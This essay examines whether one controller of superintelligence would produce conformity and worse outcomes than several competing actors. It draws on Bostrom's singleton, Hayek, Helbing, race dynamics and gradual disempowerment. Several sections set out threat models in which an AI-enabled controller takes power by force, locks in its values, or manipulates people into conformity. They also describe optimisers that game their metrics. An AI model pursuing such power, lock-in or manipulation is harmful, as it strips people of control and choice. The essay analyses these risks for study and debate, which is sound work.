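# Would centralised control of superintelligence produce conformity and worse outcomes than diversified actors?

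## What is being compared

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds human ability in virtually all fields. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying. Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, works on nothing else. People who think superintelligence is possible disagree about who should build it. Some would put the work under one body, which might be a state project, an international project or a single dominant company. Critics expect central control to reduce political and social variety, and they think separate actors who share a few rules would do better by trying different things. Defenders of a single authority answer that separate actors race one another, fight, and reduce variety even without a central planner.

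Under centralised control, one body decides who may build the most capable AI, with what aims and for whose use. The alternative is diversified actors, meaning several independent controllers of advanced AI with different aims, methods or values.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the singleton

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a lower standard than superintelligence. Writers often treat it as the stage before superintelligence, since such an AI could also help to design its successors. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on how one defines it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator thezvi reports that the business scholar Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", where "jagged" means that its ability is very uneven across tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and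 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried that model and five others on real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A system that far exceeded people in virtually all fields should easily pass such a test, so current models are not superintelligent, whether or not they count as AGI.

A singleton is a political arrangement that could exist without AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to fend off any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

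Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows many forms. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. He also counts cases with no ruler in the ordinary sense. All advanced cultures would together form a singleton if they came to hold fundamentally the same values. A moral code could also qualify if it told people to favour others who follow it, and if enough people followed it and could detect those who did not. The moral code matters here because critics of central control usually want separate actors to agree on some shared rules. Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour towards goals. The critics' own proposal might therefore be a singleton if it had a long list of prohibitions and near-perfect enforcement, but not if it had a short list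 and patchy enforcement.

Bostrom writes that singletons, world orders with a single agency at the top, "could be good, bad, or neutral". They share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race, and a tyrant could have that ability as easily as a parliament. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction using Aristotle's classification of constitutions, which separates how many people rule from whose interest they serve. On this scheme, a singleton that takes account of human welfare is a monarchy, and one that pursues only its own objectives is a tyranny. A few competing powers form an aristocracy or an oligarchy. A network of AI systems, people and firms that depend on one another is either a well-ordered polity or mob rule. Inoue considers the network the most desirable, but a good part of that verdict follows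 from defining the network by mutual dependence and the few powers by competition.

Centralised production can exist without a singleton. A government might take over all advanced AI work inside its borders while rival states continued theirs. Bostrom describes how centralised production could lead to a singleton if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. Whether a single project would ever have such a lead is a separate question.

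### Who builds the most capable AI today

As of December 2026, no single body controls the field. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. The lead changes over time and between benchmarks. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. China has dozens of developers with competitive models, and Gul's list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai,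 Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Estimates of how far they trail the Americans vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Fable 5.2 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, with a lag that could reach nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily in October, before the latest American releases, put the gap at around 3 percent. Developers elsewhere are smaller; *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) mentions Sarvam AI, an Indian company that has begun to sell a service that runs models for customers.

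### Four things that come apart

A count of companies does not show how diverse this field is, or how diverse a world that relied on its products would be. The debate often runs together four things:

- the number of controllers, meaning bodies with the final say over who builds the most capable AI and what it is for;
- the number of independent lines of development, meaning research efforts that choose their own methods and do not copy one another;
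- the similarity of the systems that result;
- the diversity of values and ways of life in the society that lives with those systems.

The number of controllers can be smaller than the number of companies, because a company does not always have the final say over its own work. Suppose ten companies need a licence from the same authority. If the authority only checks that they guard their models against theft, there are ten controllers. If it decides which of them may build, and for what purpose, the authority is the only controller.

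How similar two systems are depends on which problems they get right, which a total score doesn't show. If two systems each solve 80 problems out of 100 and both fail on the same 20, a user with access to both is no better off than a user with one. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on only about 4 problems (a fifth of 20), so a user with both can solve about 96, provided that someone can tell the right answer from the wrong one. Correlation is the degree to which systems succeed and fail on the same problems. A monoculture is a situation in which many decisions rest on the same or very similar systems.

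Two systems with nearly equal overall scores can therefore have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. These subject scores are also totals, so they don't show whether the two models fail on the same problems.

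One international project could pay for five rival designs. Each team would have its own staff and its own theory of how to build the system, and the project would forbid them to exchange results before a fixed date. The systems might then differ a great deal despite having a single controller. This case is hypothetical, but Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy, and he suggests that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that served its goals. That diversity would depend on the controller, because a project that can fund five teams can also close four of them once it prefers the fifth, and no outsider can reopen them. Five independent companies do not share that weakness, even if they pursue the same five designs.

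The opposite case is five companies that have separate owners and compete hard but build nearly the same product. They buy the same chips, train on the same text and tune their models to the same tests. Some of this is already happening. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that Chinese and American laboratories largely do their pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, on the same mostly Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers. Shivam reports that Apple will base its future foundation models on Google's Gemini. Many observers also believe that Chinese laboratories have advanced by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, though several of those laboratories deny it.

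However, shared inputs need not lead to identical systems. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training took 67% of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share of post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes a model's skills and behaviour, would rise from about 5% to 55%. Companies have more room to differ in post-training, but they may also use it to chase the same customers and benchmark scores, so the figures show only an opportunity to differ.

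The variety in a society can change independently of how many actors control superintelligence. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that is almost undetectable in daily life and enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, while the inhabitants pursue disparate goals much as citizens of a liberal democracy do. Conversely, five rival companies could sell advice to the same public and nudge it towards the same opinions and habits. In this dispute, conformity means a lasting fall in the variety of institutions, ways of life, opinions or lines of research. Anyone arguing that central control produces conformity has to show how a small number of controllers would cause that fall.

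### What "suboptimal" can mean

Critics who call centralised control suboptimal may mean any of several things, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

The simplest complaint about centralised control is that a single centre would find worse solutions to problems. Groups sometimes settle on one answer before anyone has tried the better ones (premature convergence), and a central body that backs a single research programme might do this on a very large scale. This is the easiest complaint to test, because observers can score the answers to some problems.

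A world under one authority might also recover less easily from errors, even if it made fewer of them. Bostrom notes that when a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system today, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these would happen in a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." He adds that a good singleton might reduce the danger by maintaining a range of different societies within itself.

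Having several actors gives this kind of protection only if they don't all fail together. Gul argues that China's AI industry has "no single point of failure", because the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two companies blundered badly. That seems right for blunders by single companies, but a shortage of advanced chips can hold back many companies at once. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American export rules have allegedly delayed new models at one leading Chinese developer. Some Chinese companies are reducing their exposure to these rules. According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

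Another objection to centralised control is that it could take away the freedom to live differently. Suppose a central authority's policies made everyone healthier and richer. A religious community that had to give up its own schools and courts would still have lost something, and a higher average income would not show that the loss was worth it. Competition can take away the same freedom without anyone giving an order. If every community has to adopt the same technology to avoid falling behind, its members have little choice left.

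The largest complaint is that lock-in would make the long-term future less valuable than it could have been. Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. How bad this would be depends on one's ethics. If there is one best way to live, variety is useful mainly for finding it, and a society that had found it would lose little by conforming. If there are many good ways to live, or if people's present values contain serious unnoticed mistakes, the loss from early uniformity could be large.

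All four complaints need a baseline. Strictly, "suboptimal" means worse than the best available option, so both centralised control and its alternative could be suboptimal. We learn little about the choice between one controller and several by comparing a good version of one with a bad version of the other, such as a wise and restrained world authority with an arms race, or a peaceful federation of free societies with a world dictatorship. A fair comparison considers how each arrangement would probably turn out, including its likely failures.

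### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied these questions using mathematical models of group problem solving and of shared power, experiments on groups that search for answers together or apart, measurements of today's AI systems, history, and assessments of concrete plans. No one has observed superintelligence. Inoue calls the singleton and its rivals "thought experiments" and holds that they cannot, by definition, be empirically validated. The scenarios as a whole cannot be tested at present, but some of their steps can be studied. For example, researchers can test whether people who see one another's answers stop exploring sooner, and count how often rival models make the same mistake.

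Such findings are hard to apply to a superintelligence. A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, which may not hold for systems far more able than people. An experiment may last an hour and involve a puzzle with a known answer, and human institutions can still correct today's AI systems. There have been many empires and monopolies but no singleton, since every one of them had neighbours, competitors or at least successors. Bostrom considers the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government.

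## Why one controller might produce conformity

The argument that central control would lead to conformity, and that conformity would do harm, has five steps:

1. One body controls the production of superintelligence.
2. That body therefore decides what the systems aim at and who may use them.
3. Optimising for one aim makes institutions and behaviour more alike.
4. With less variety, a society searches less well for solutions, corrects fewer of its errors and recovers more slowly from shocks.
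5. People end up worse off than they would have been under several controllers.

By definition, centralised production gives one body power over superintelligence's aims and use, but the body can exercise that power lightly or heavily. It might train the only frontier model and license hundreds of companies to adapt it for their own customers, or it might require its approval for every use. Licensing would put much less pressure on people to live alike, unless the body used the licences to dictate what the companies could do.

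### Diversity as a safeguard

Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich made much of this case before today's chatbots existed. He and eight co-authors published a manifesto in German in 2015, and Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) brought out the English version, Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*

They argue that nobody can determine the best goal function, the rule an optimiser uses to rank outcomes. A government could aim for income per head, sustainability, happiness or life expectancy, and people often find out only afterwards which aim would have been best. If different groups pursue different goals, some may be ready for a problem nobody foresaw. A central controller could hedge by mixing several goals, but it would still have to decide how much each counts, and everyone would live with the same mixture.

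The authors also expect a central controller to lose local knowledge. In the Scientific American article, they claim that society's complexity grows faster than the volume of data, which grows faster than the capacity to process it. A superintelligence would then have to ignore many local facts. The authors consider local control better for systems that change quickly and unpredictably, such as city traffic. Their claim about growth rates is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of social complexity.

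They illustrate the danger of large interventions with the 2009 swine flu epidemic, when a campaign urged everyone in Germany to get vaccinated and some of those who did developed narcolepsy. They consider it fortunate that more people did not follow the advice. The example shows how a population that makes different choices limits its exposure to any one mistake, but it leaves out the illness that the vaccine prevented, so it does not show that Germans were better off ignoring the campaign.

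On one account, collective intelligence works only if people look for information and make decisions independently. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is right about 78% of the time. If all three repeat the advice of one system, the vote is only as accurate as that system. A superintelligence that was right 95% of the time would easily beat the independent vote, which is a difficulty for the argument. However, the three people would have little chance of noticing when it was wrong.

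Helbing and his co-authors consider "sociodiversity" as important as biodiversity, and Helbing develops the comparison in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015). He expects that an attempt to run society like a perfect machine would put minorities under pressure, because the people in charge would see them as a source of "unnecessary complexity". Many people would then behave similarly, which he calls a "diversity collapse", and society would work less well, much as an ecosystem does when it loses species. Innovation would suffer too, because it starts with minorities and needs room for mistakes. His example of a useful mistake is porcelain, which came out of attempts to make gold.

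The comparison with an ecosystem explains why people worry about conformity, but it doesn't prove them right, because some differences are just a nuisance. For example, differing railway gauges stop trains at a border. Helbing partly allows for this by recommending interoperability, which lets different systems work together without becoming the same. Mathematical models of diverse problem solvers can be used to test more precisely when variety helps.

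### From making AI to steering people

The Scientific American article criticises data-driven government. It discusses Singapore, China's plans for a "Citizen Score", and "big nudging", in which a state uses large amounts of personal data to steer its citizens' choices. Such a state already has authority over its citizens and the means to watch them, while a body that makes superintelligence might have neither. A company with a monopoly on electricity does not decide what its customers cook, so critics of centralised production have to explain why a monopoly on advanced AI would be different.

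The most plausible explanation is that people would depend on a superintelligence to make their decisions, whereas they depend on electricity to carry them out. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might produce conformity in radiology. Junior doctors who train with an AI system's annotations learn to notice what the system marks. Senior doctors get less practice working without it, so they lose some of their skill and catch fewer of its errors. The system is then trained on the doctors' confirmations, and the variety of diagnoses shrinks. This scenario is hypothetical, but every step is familiar from other kinds of automation, and nobody has to order it. If one body made the only system good enough for hospitals, courts and schools, that body's choices could spread through all of them in this way.

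Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) warn in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that centralising economic power can lead to centralised political power. A body with a decisive lead in AI might also take control by force, as Bostrom described. Force would give the controller the most complete power over society, but it requires the most extreme assumptions. Dependence requires much weaker assumptions, though it could also arise under several companies if their products were nearly the same.

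### One aim, many methods

One controller might produce conformity because it did not know how places differ and issued the same orders everywhere. If it knew enough about each town, a superintelligence with a single aim might treat them all differently, just as a planner who wanted the largest possible harvest would grow rice in wet valleys and wheat on dry plains. Conformity could also arise if the controller imposed its aim on people who disagreed with it. Better knowledge of soils would not help a community that would rather leave its land as forest.

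Personalised steering makes conformity even harder to predict. Helbing and his co-authors argue that it traps people in "filter bubbles", where they mostly meet their own opinions, and splits society into groups that no longer understand each other. If so, tools that could make everyone conform could also polarise them. Polarisation could still reduce diversity, because two hostile camps might contain less variety than the many local circles they replaced. But critics cannot assume that a controller with powerful tools of persuasion would push everybody in one direction.

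### Whether a centre could know enough

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that a central authority cannot know how places differ. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he opposed central economic planning, arguing that the relevant facts are never "given" to a single mind. They exist as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. His examples include a shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. A planner cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details.

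Markets deal with this problem through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but he thought that decisions that depend on local circumstances had to be left to the "man on the spot".

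Hayek was concerned with wasted knowledge and did not set out to predict conformity, but the two are connected because a planner who sees only categories will tend to give everyone in a category the same order.

A superintelligence might gather what Hayek's planner could not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine this possibility with a model of a firm that has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Whoever owns the shops has a stronger bargaining position and therefore more reason to invest effort in them. The answer depends on two numbers. One is λ, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together. The other is α, the share of that effort's value (before the gain from joint direction) that the manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

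λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the bargaining rule, which gives a manager's option of working alone three times the weight of pairing up with headquarters. If managers could realise half the value alone, central ownership would be sure to do better once joint direction multiplied the value of their effort by more than 2.5. If they could realise none of it alone, any gain from joint direction would be enough.

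That result leaves out local knowledge. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add knowledge that only the managers can hold, Hayek's conclusion holds again, and the firm produces more if the managers own the shops. They then argue that advanced AI turns such knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. Walmart's analysts, for example, can use sales records to learn that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which once only the local shopkeeper would have known. AI also lets a centre process far more information than any human executive could, and both changes favour central control.

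The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the effect could run the other way. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters often holds knowledge that is hard to write down, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A café owner with advanced AI might therefore no longer need the chain. He adds that this depends on wide access to AI, and that competition between several models would limit their developers' power. Centralised production would remove that competition, so the café owner could become independent only if the controller allowed it.

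In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a computerised planner with two kinds of simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. Across ten test economies, the planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. However, only the planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others. In a typical economy, about 41% of the sectors had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the experiment does not establish that planning is superior. Neither the planner nor the firms could discover new products or methods, so the simulation also leaves out one of the main advantages claimed for a varied society.

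Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* takes Hayek to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed information. That seems too strong. Hayek's point was about what a planner can learn from statistics, and a system that reads messages, camera feeds and sales records could learn much more. A better reply for Hayek's side is that a central controller would have to watch people closely to collect this information. Helbing argues that surveillance frightens people, minorities above all, and that privacy gives people room to explore new ideas. The surveillance that gave a controller the knowledge it needed might therefore also make people more cautious and more alike.

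Even a controller that knew every local fact would still have to choose which aims to pursue. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, everyone shares in a single quantity, the firm's output, but the people in a society do not agree on what they are trying to produce.

### When people respond to the system

Trivedi and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, object that the facts would change while a superintelligence gathered them, because people would react to it. When employers use software to screen applicants, for instance, applicants may rewrite their résumés and recruiters may change their criteria. Trivedi and colleagues call a superintelligence "solipsistic" if its makers ignore such reactions and treat the world as a fixed source of data.

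Endogenous non-stationarity means that deploying a system changes the world it learned from, because people, institutions and other machines adapt to it. In the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from situation s to situation s′ after an action a is fixed. Once others adapt, that probability depends on the system's whole policy π, so the correct expression is P<sub>π</sub>(s′ | s, a). The harder the system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason people have to change the behaviour that produced it.

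A superintelligence could also try to predict these reactions, but Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would succeed. Nobody has data on how people behave around a superintelligence, because none has existed. People may change their behaviour once they know that it is being predicted, so each forecast would have to account for its own effect on them. The number of possible combinations of reactions also soon becomes too large to compute.

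These are good reasons to doubt a fixed plan, but they count for less against a controller that keeps adjusting. Trivedi and colleagues themselves note that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and habits take months or years. A superintelligence might not need to foresee every reaction if it noticed each one quickly.

Their argument is also about how developers build AI, and separate developers can make the same mistake. In one of their examples, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking, which leaves some tables empty and hundreds of people unable to get a meal. Trivedi and colleagues concede that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing. They prefer several systems partly because one system would be a single point of failure. If its aims were subtly wrong, there would be no backup and no competitor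 to expose the fault.

A controller could tolerate people who are hard to predict, or it could make them more predictable. People are easier to plan for when they share the same habits and have few alternatives, so making them more predictable could mean making them conform. Trivedi and colleagues warn that an optimiser may deal with disagreement about values by forcing or nudging people to conform.

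Current training methods may already produce a mild form of conformity. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that score well. According to Trivedi and colleagues, this combines different preferences through an implicit voting rule and does not preserve the spread of opinion. A minority view can easily disappear. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters want a model to advise adult children to put their own careers first, and 30 want it to put duty to parents first. A model that always gave the more popular answer would never give the one those 30 raters preferred. A developer could avoid this by having the model ask users about their values or present both views. But if a single controller failed to do so, the minority could not turn to another developer.

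Surveys of what people want would not fully protect them either. Trivedi and colleagues stress that preferences change through contact with the system. If a superintelligence gradually taught everyone to enjoy the same things, later surveys might show high satisfaction and little demand for anything else.

### Why the errors might last

Conformity would do less harm if people could easily reverse it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that societies can settle into any of several stable patterns, some much better than others, and that a powerful optimiser might tip a society into a bad one. Habits, infrastructure and the need to use whatever everyone else uses could then make that pattern very hard to leave. This lock-in could happen without any ruler intending it, but a controller could also create it on purpose, for example by fixing its own values in the aims of every later system.

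Helbing is more optimistic. He thinks someone probably could run a society through surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but expects that it "would not work well and not for long". If he is right, central control would cause a disaster and then collapse, perhaps long before it could make anyone's values permanent. Critics who fear permanent lock-in must therefore assume a controller competent enough to last, which makes it harder to argue that it would be hopeless at running a complex society. The two worries are compatible only if holding on to power is easier than governing well. That may be so, since a controller can stop rivals from building AI without knowing how to run a good school system.

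Those in charge might also become worse over time. Helbing warns that powerful tools will always attract people who strive for power, including criminals and extremists. Sole control of superintelligence would offer them more power than any other position. The leader of an ordinary company or state depends on staff who can refuse orders and on customers or voters who can withdraw their support. If AI systems did most of the work, the leader would need fewer people and so would hear fewer objections. Corruption need not lead to conformity, because a ruler who only wanted money might leave people's customs alone. But a ruler who feared losing their position would have more reason to suppress dissent, and with it some of the variety from which better ideas come.

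### A controller that leaves most things alone

Defenders of a single authority can deny that it would optimise society for one aim. It might enforce only a few rules, like Bostrom's nearly invisible singleton. A rule against slavery excludes some societies but permits countless others, whereas a controller instructed to maximise life expectancy would have a reason to change every society except the one that ranked highest. If the controller enforced only a short list of prohibitions, conformity would not follow from central control.

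Its makers could also instruct the system to value variety, but they would have to define variety in a way that the system could measure. Trivedi and colleagues observe that a measure often stops reflecting the goal behind it once a system optimises for it. A controller with a target for the number of living languages might keep hundreds alive in subsidised villages while everyone's working life became the same. It might also count political parties as variety even if they never disagreed about anything important.

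Bostrom suggests, more persuasively, that a superintelligent singleton might increase its own diversity out of self-interest. This reply becomes stronger as the evidence that diversity is beneficial grows. But a controller would have no self-interested reason to permit experiments that threatened its position, such as a region building its own superintelligence or a movement to replace the central authority. It could encourage variety in medicine, music and farming while suppressing variety in the control of AI.

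It is unclear what would keep a controller restrained if it had no rivals. Its founders could try to write the limits permanently into the AI system, but they would have to get the rules right the first time, because permanent rules are themselves a form of lock-in. If they allowed amendments, whoever controlled the amendments could remove the limits.

Founders might instead divide control within a single project, for instance by requiring several governments to approve any change in the system's aims. Each government would then have some protection against the others, provided that it could enforce its veto. A government with a formal veto but no experts of its own and no means of switching the system off would still depend on the goodwill of the people running the project.

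## Why separate actors might do worse

Several independent controllers might show no more restraint than one. A developer who wanted two more years for safety work might not dare to take them if a rival was about to finish. People who favour a single authority usually start from this problem. They can admit that a world authority would be clumsy and even reduce variety, and still think competition would be worse.

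### A race that neither side wants

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes how a race could make superintelligence more dangerous. Developers who wanted to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid safeguards that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. An invented example shows why they might do this even if they would all prefer to be careful.

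Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. A developer that rushes is sure to beat a careful rival, but a rushed system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and both developers lose 100. The table shows each developer's average result, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
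|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A rushes** | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 60 instead of 50, and if B rushes, A gets 20 instead of −20. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not help, since each developer would gain by breaking it. A single owner of both projects would have no rival to beat and could collect the whole prize by being careful.

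The result depends on the numbers. If each developer lost 200 in a disaster, one that rushed against a careful rival would expect only 40, so two developers who trusted each other would both stay careful. Each would still rush if it expected the other to, which makes trust the main problem. Developers would also have less reason to rush if second place were worth something. If the runner-up received 80 and the loss from a disaster stayed at its original value, two careful developers would expect 90 each, and one that rushed alone would expect 60. Developers therefore have most reason to rush if they think the winner will be able to shut everyone else out, so the prospect of a singleton could make the race to create it more dangerous.

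Regulation can change the incentives without changing who owns the projects. In the table, rushing is never worthwhile if it carries an average penalty of more than 40. A fine of 50 would be enough if the regulator caught offenders 90% of the time.

Rival states have no regulator above them, so they would need inspections and some way of punishing cheats to enforce an agreement. Efforts to control nuclear weapons have had mixed results. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. But the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads at the peak, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

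Bostrom also uses nuclear history to show how a race can lead people to take a risk they understand. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted the world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

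A world authority would have been free to wait those ten years, but it might not have wanted to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon make it possible to prevent death from old age, so anyone who cares a lot about their own survival has a reason to want it quickly. An elderly ruler with no rivals could rush for that reason alone.

### What competition selects for

Even if a race caused no disaster, it could end badly if the competition never stopped. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that evolution could produce ever more capable beings while eliminating everything we care about. People enjoy humour, love, games and art, but these take time and resources. If minds could be copied and redesigned, the fastest-spreading types might be those that spent nothing on them. In a darker version, minds hand more and more of their work to specialised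 modules until nobody conscious is left.

Small differences in growth could have this effect. Suppose one group reinvests everything it earns and grows by 5% a year, while another spends a fifth of its income on enjoying life and grows by 4%. If they start out equal, the second group will have less than 1% of the total wealth after 500 years.

However, the second group would also be hundreds of millions of times richer than when it started, so its shrinking share would not by itself mean extinction. It would be in danger only if both groups needed something scarce, such as land or energy, and the first group could outbid it or take its share by force. This seems likely in the long run, because growth at these rates would reach physical limits within centuries.

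It is also unclear whether selection favours joyless workers. Competition often rewards being different, as when a small firm serves customers whom large firms neglect. People's taste for art and play may have evolved because it helped them, for example by letting them show their abilities to possible partners and allies. But Bostrom worries that future minds may have easier ways to prove what they can do, such as letting others inspect them directly. Nobody knows how much of what we value would still be useful then.

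Bostrom's remedy is to change which traits succeed, which he calls "reshaping the fitness function for the population" in his note on singletons. A world authority might tax those who cut everything but work out of their lives and subsidise those who did not. If one country tried this alone, its rivals could outgrow it. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example involving AI workers whose welfare matters. Places that banned mistreating them would have higher costs and might lose business to places that allowed it.

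States already limit competition without a world government. Many restrict working hours and ban child labour, and they have survived. But AI could make their competitive disadvantage grow much faster than it does now. A drawback of subsidising worthwhile lives is that somebody has to decide which lives qualify. If a world authority subsidised art and family life but counted solitary prayer as idleness, it would protect some ways of living from the market and itself put pressure on others.

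### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could also take power away from people without killing them or changing what they enjoy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues this on the grounds that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, the people who run institutions have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

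Competition between separate actors could reduce people's influence even if no one plans it. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with faster and cheaper AI systems. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. These changes can reinforce each other, since people who lose their incomes also lose some of the political influence they would have needed to protect those incomes. Eventually even the heads of companies and governments might be unable to change course without falling behind.

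A single authority could slow this down because it would have no competitors to fear. But in this argument, people lose influence because AI can replace them, and it could also replace them under a single controller. That controller could keep people in important jobs but would have little need to.

Laws could protect people's influence whether control of superintelligence was centralised or divided, for instance by giving every citizen a share in the profits of AI companies or by requiring human judges. A country that passed such laws when others did not would lose output. If human judges slowed trials but hardly affected the rest of the economy, the country could easily bear the loss. But a rule that humans had to approve every military decision might be too dangerous to keep if the country's enemies had no such rule.

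### Technologies that could devastate everyone

The dangers described so far come from ordinary incentives, but some technologies could be disastrous even if almost everybody behaved well. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial, but there might be a black one still inside. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Punishment would deter most people from using one, but probably not the few hundred who would each be willing to destroy a city.

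Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. And people and states have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

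The third feature, a wide range of motives, is awkward for those who value diversity because it is part of what makes the world vulnerable. Bostrom doubts that making people's motives more alike would do much against weapons that anyone can make, since a handful of attackers might be enough to cause mass destruction. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to do so might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He therefore looks mainly to policing and global governance.

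How far a single authority would help depends on the kind of danger:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What a single authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Home-made nuclear bombs | Help only if it can watch individuals closely |
| Powerful actors gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Disarm both sides and inspect them |
| Many small actions add up | Much worse global warming | Make every state do its part |
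| A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little, because even actors who coordinated well would go ahead |

Bostrom names AI as one possible source of the second kind of danger. Superintelligence could also belong in the last row, if its makers took every reasonable precaution and still made a mistake. One authority would then have no advantage over several, and might do worse if rival researchers would have spotted the mistake.

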